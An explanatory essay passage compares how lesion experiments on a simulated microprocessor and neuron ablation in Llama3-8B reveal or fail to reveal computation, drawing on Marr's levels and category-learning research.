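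"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes disabling one transistor at a time in a simulated chip and recording whether each of three video games still started. About 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, about as many made no difference, and 186 were necessary for only one game. The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that many programs use, so this result doesn't show that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong. Other methods detected activity that followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading from or writing to memory, but none of them showed how the chip processes information.

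Jonas and Kording suggest that a better theory would have helped, because they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained them. They also say that experiments isolating one operation would be more informative. Nikankin and colleagues had both advantages, since they knew the right answers and gave the language models only arithmetic problems. They therefore learned much more from disabling a group of neurons than Jonas and Kording did from disabling transistors during a video game.

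Love recommends starting at Marr's middle level, with a model of the algorithm that researchers can compare with both the ideal solution and the brain. For decades, psychologists couldn't settle whether people learn a category by remembering examples or by forming an average, because models of both kinds fitted people's choices in a standard task. Love and colleagues compared the models' internal changes with brain activity during that task, and the activity was a better fit for the model based on remembered examples.

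For a language model doing arithmetic, the ideal solution gives the correct answer but doesn't show researchers what to look for inside the model. A computer chip's adders pass a carry from one digit to the next. Someone who searched Llama3-8B only for a circuit like that would probably have missed the neurons that respond when the answer falls within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues found them by plotting each neuron's activity for many pairs of numbers, without assuming that the model adds the way people or computer chips do.
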